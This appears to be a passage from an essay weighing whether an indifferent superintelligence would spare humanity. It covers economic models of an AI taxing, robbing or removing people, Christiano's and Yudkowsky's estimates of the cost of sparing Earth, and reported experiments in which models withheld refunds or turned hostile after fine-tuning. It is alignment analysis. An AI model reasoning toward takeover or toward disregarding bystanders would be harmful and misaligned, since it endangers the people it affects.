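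Grace concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, and that people would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us if they could communicate. In a post written partly in response to hers, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Being able to talk lets people propose a trade, but they still need something to offer. If they offer to leave, they also need somewhere to go.

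### Taxing people or replacing them

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how an all-powerful AI with no concern for people would treat those who produce something it wants, such as zinc. If it steals everything, it gets S at once, but people then have less reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later period. If it taxes them, it gets a moderate amount, T, every time. Let δ be how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. It prefers taxation when

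$$\delta\,(S-s)\;\ge\;S-T$$

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, the AI will tax people rather than steal from them if δ is at least 4/9. Thompson expects an AI with backups and no natural lifespan to be patient, and therefore to rule like a rational autocrat. By the same logic, he argues, a patient slave owner leaves people enough to stay productive. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they needed to live on.

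But the AI in this model can't replace people. Suppose it could clear the valley for a one-off cost of 20 and then get 8 in every period from its own machines, 2 more than the tax brings in. If δ is 0.5, the extra income is worth only 4 in total, so the AI leaves people where they are. If δ is 0.95, it is worth 40, so the AI removes them. Patience kept the AI from robbing people, but here it gives the AI a reason to remove them. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want people's output, and that reason weakens as machines get cheaper.

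### The price of sparing the Earth

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no use for people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they care little about. In terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, the AI would gain so little by taking our resources that even a very weak concern for us could outweigh that gain.

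In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its energy for people could therefore leave a gap twice as large as needed, while one willing to give up a trillionth could let through only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

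The comparison is imperfect because the sunlight already reaches us, so the AI would be taking it away rather than declining to give it. Many rich people would refuse a stranger $77, but very few would kill her for it. Still, that difference matters only to someone who thinks taking is worse than not giving, and a completely indifferent AI wouldn't think so.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. An AI would give up very little by sparing us only if it were secure and could wait. AIs at war with one another might not be able to delay even a few days, and a weaker AI might kill people to win a conflict with them.

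### Concern for what?

Soares replied that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he said it might then build an improved version of humanity, which he would still count as killing us. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could set them on a path to learning the meaning of friendship. Christiano answered that most people would consult those they were trying to help, find that they didn't want to be murdered, and not murder them.

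Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might not care about people at all. In *Orthogonality*, another page that accompanies their book, two birds believe that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One thinks that rich aliens would surely spend a tiny fraction of their wealth on correct nests. The other replies that correct nests wouldn't be a priority for the aliens at all, not even a low one.

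Christiano's main evidence is that humans care a little about weaker creatures. As Soares summarised the reasoning, this one example might lead us to start with about a 50 per cent chance that the next kind of mind will also care a little. Arguments about how unusual humans are might lower that to 10 per cent, but hardly to 0.1 per cent. The example is open to dispute, though. One commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens.

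Another commenter asked why an AI that was slightly kind wouldn't also slightly enjoy its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with their own wishes, but he was disputing the claim that it wouldn't care either way. If sparing people takes as few resources as he thinks, a slight dislike of them could decide their fate as easily as a slight concern for them.

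### Looking for small amounts of concern

Researchers could test whether an AI has slight concern for people by letting it prevent harm to a bystander by giving up 1 per cent of its score, then 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent. The AI should have no reason to expect praise, punishment or future help. If Christiano is right, many AIs should help once the sacrifice is small enough. An AI with no such concern would not give up any of its score. Researchers could also let the AI replace the bystander with someone happier while losing little of its score, and see whether it asks the bystander first.

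The results so far are mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy in the Sugarscape trials. Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a refund that was small compared with its balance, though its instructions were ruthless. Both models' developers had trained them to be helpful and could retrain them, so an AI that cared about people might behave the same way as one that only found it useful to seem caring.

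It is also unclear whether such concern would last. A little training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile to people in some of its answers, which supports Soares's doubts. But a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argued that an AI with any kindness would try to preserve it while improving itself. Researchers could examine this by letting a model that accepts a loss to spare bystanders help train its successor, then repeating the test on the successor. The result would support Christiano's view if the successor still accepted the loss and still asked people what they wanted. If it no longer accepted the loss, or if it protected the landlord's account and left his tenants without water, that would support Soares's view.
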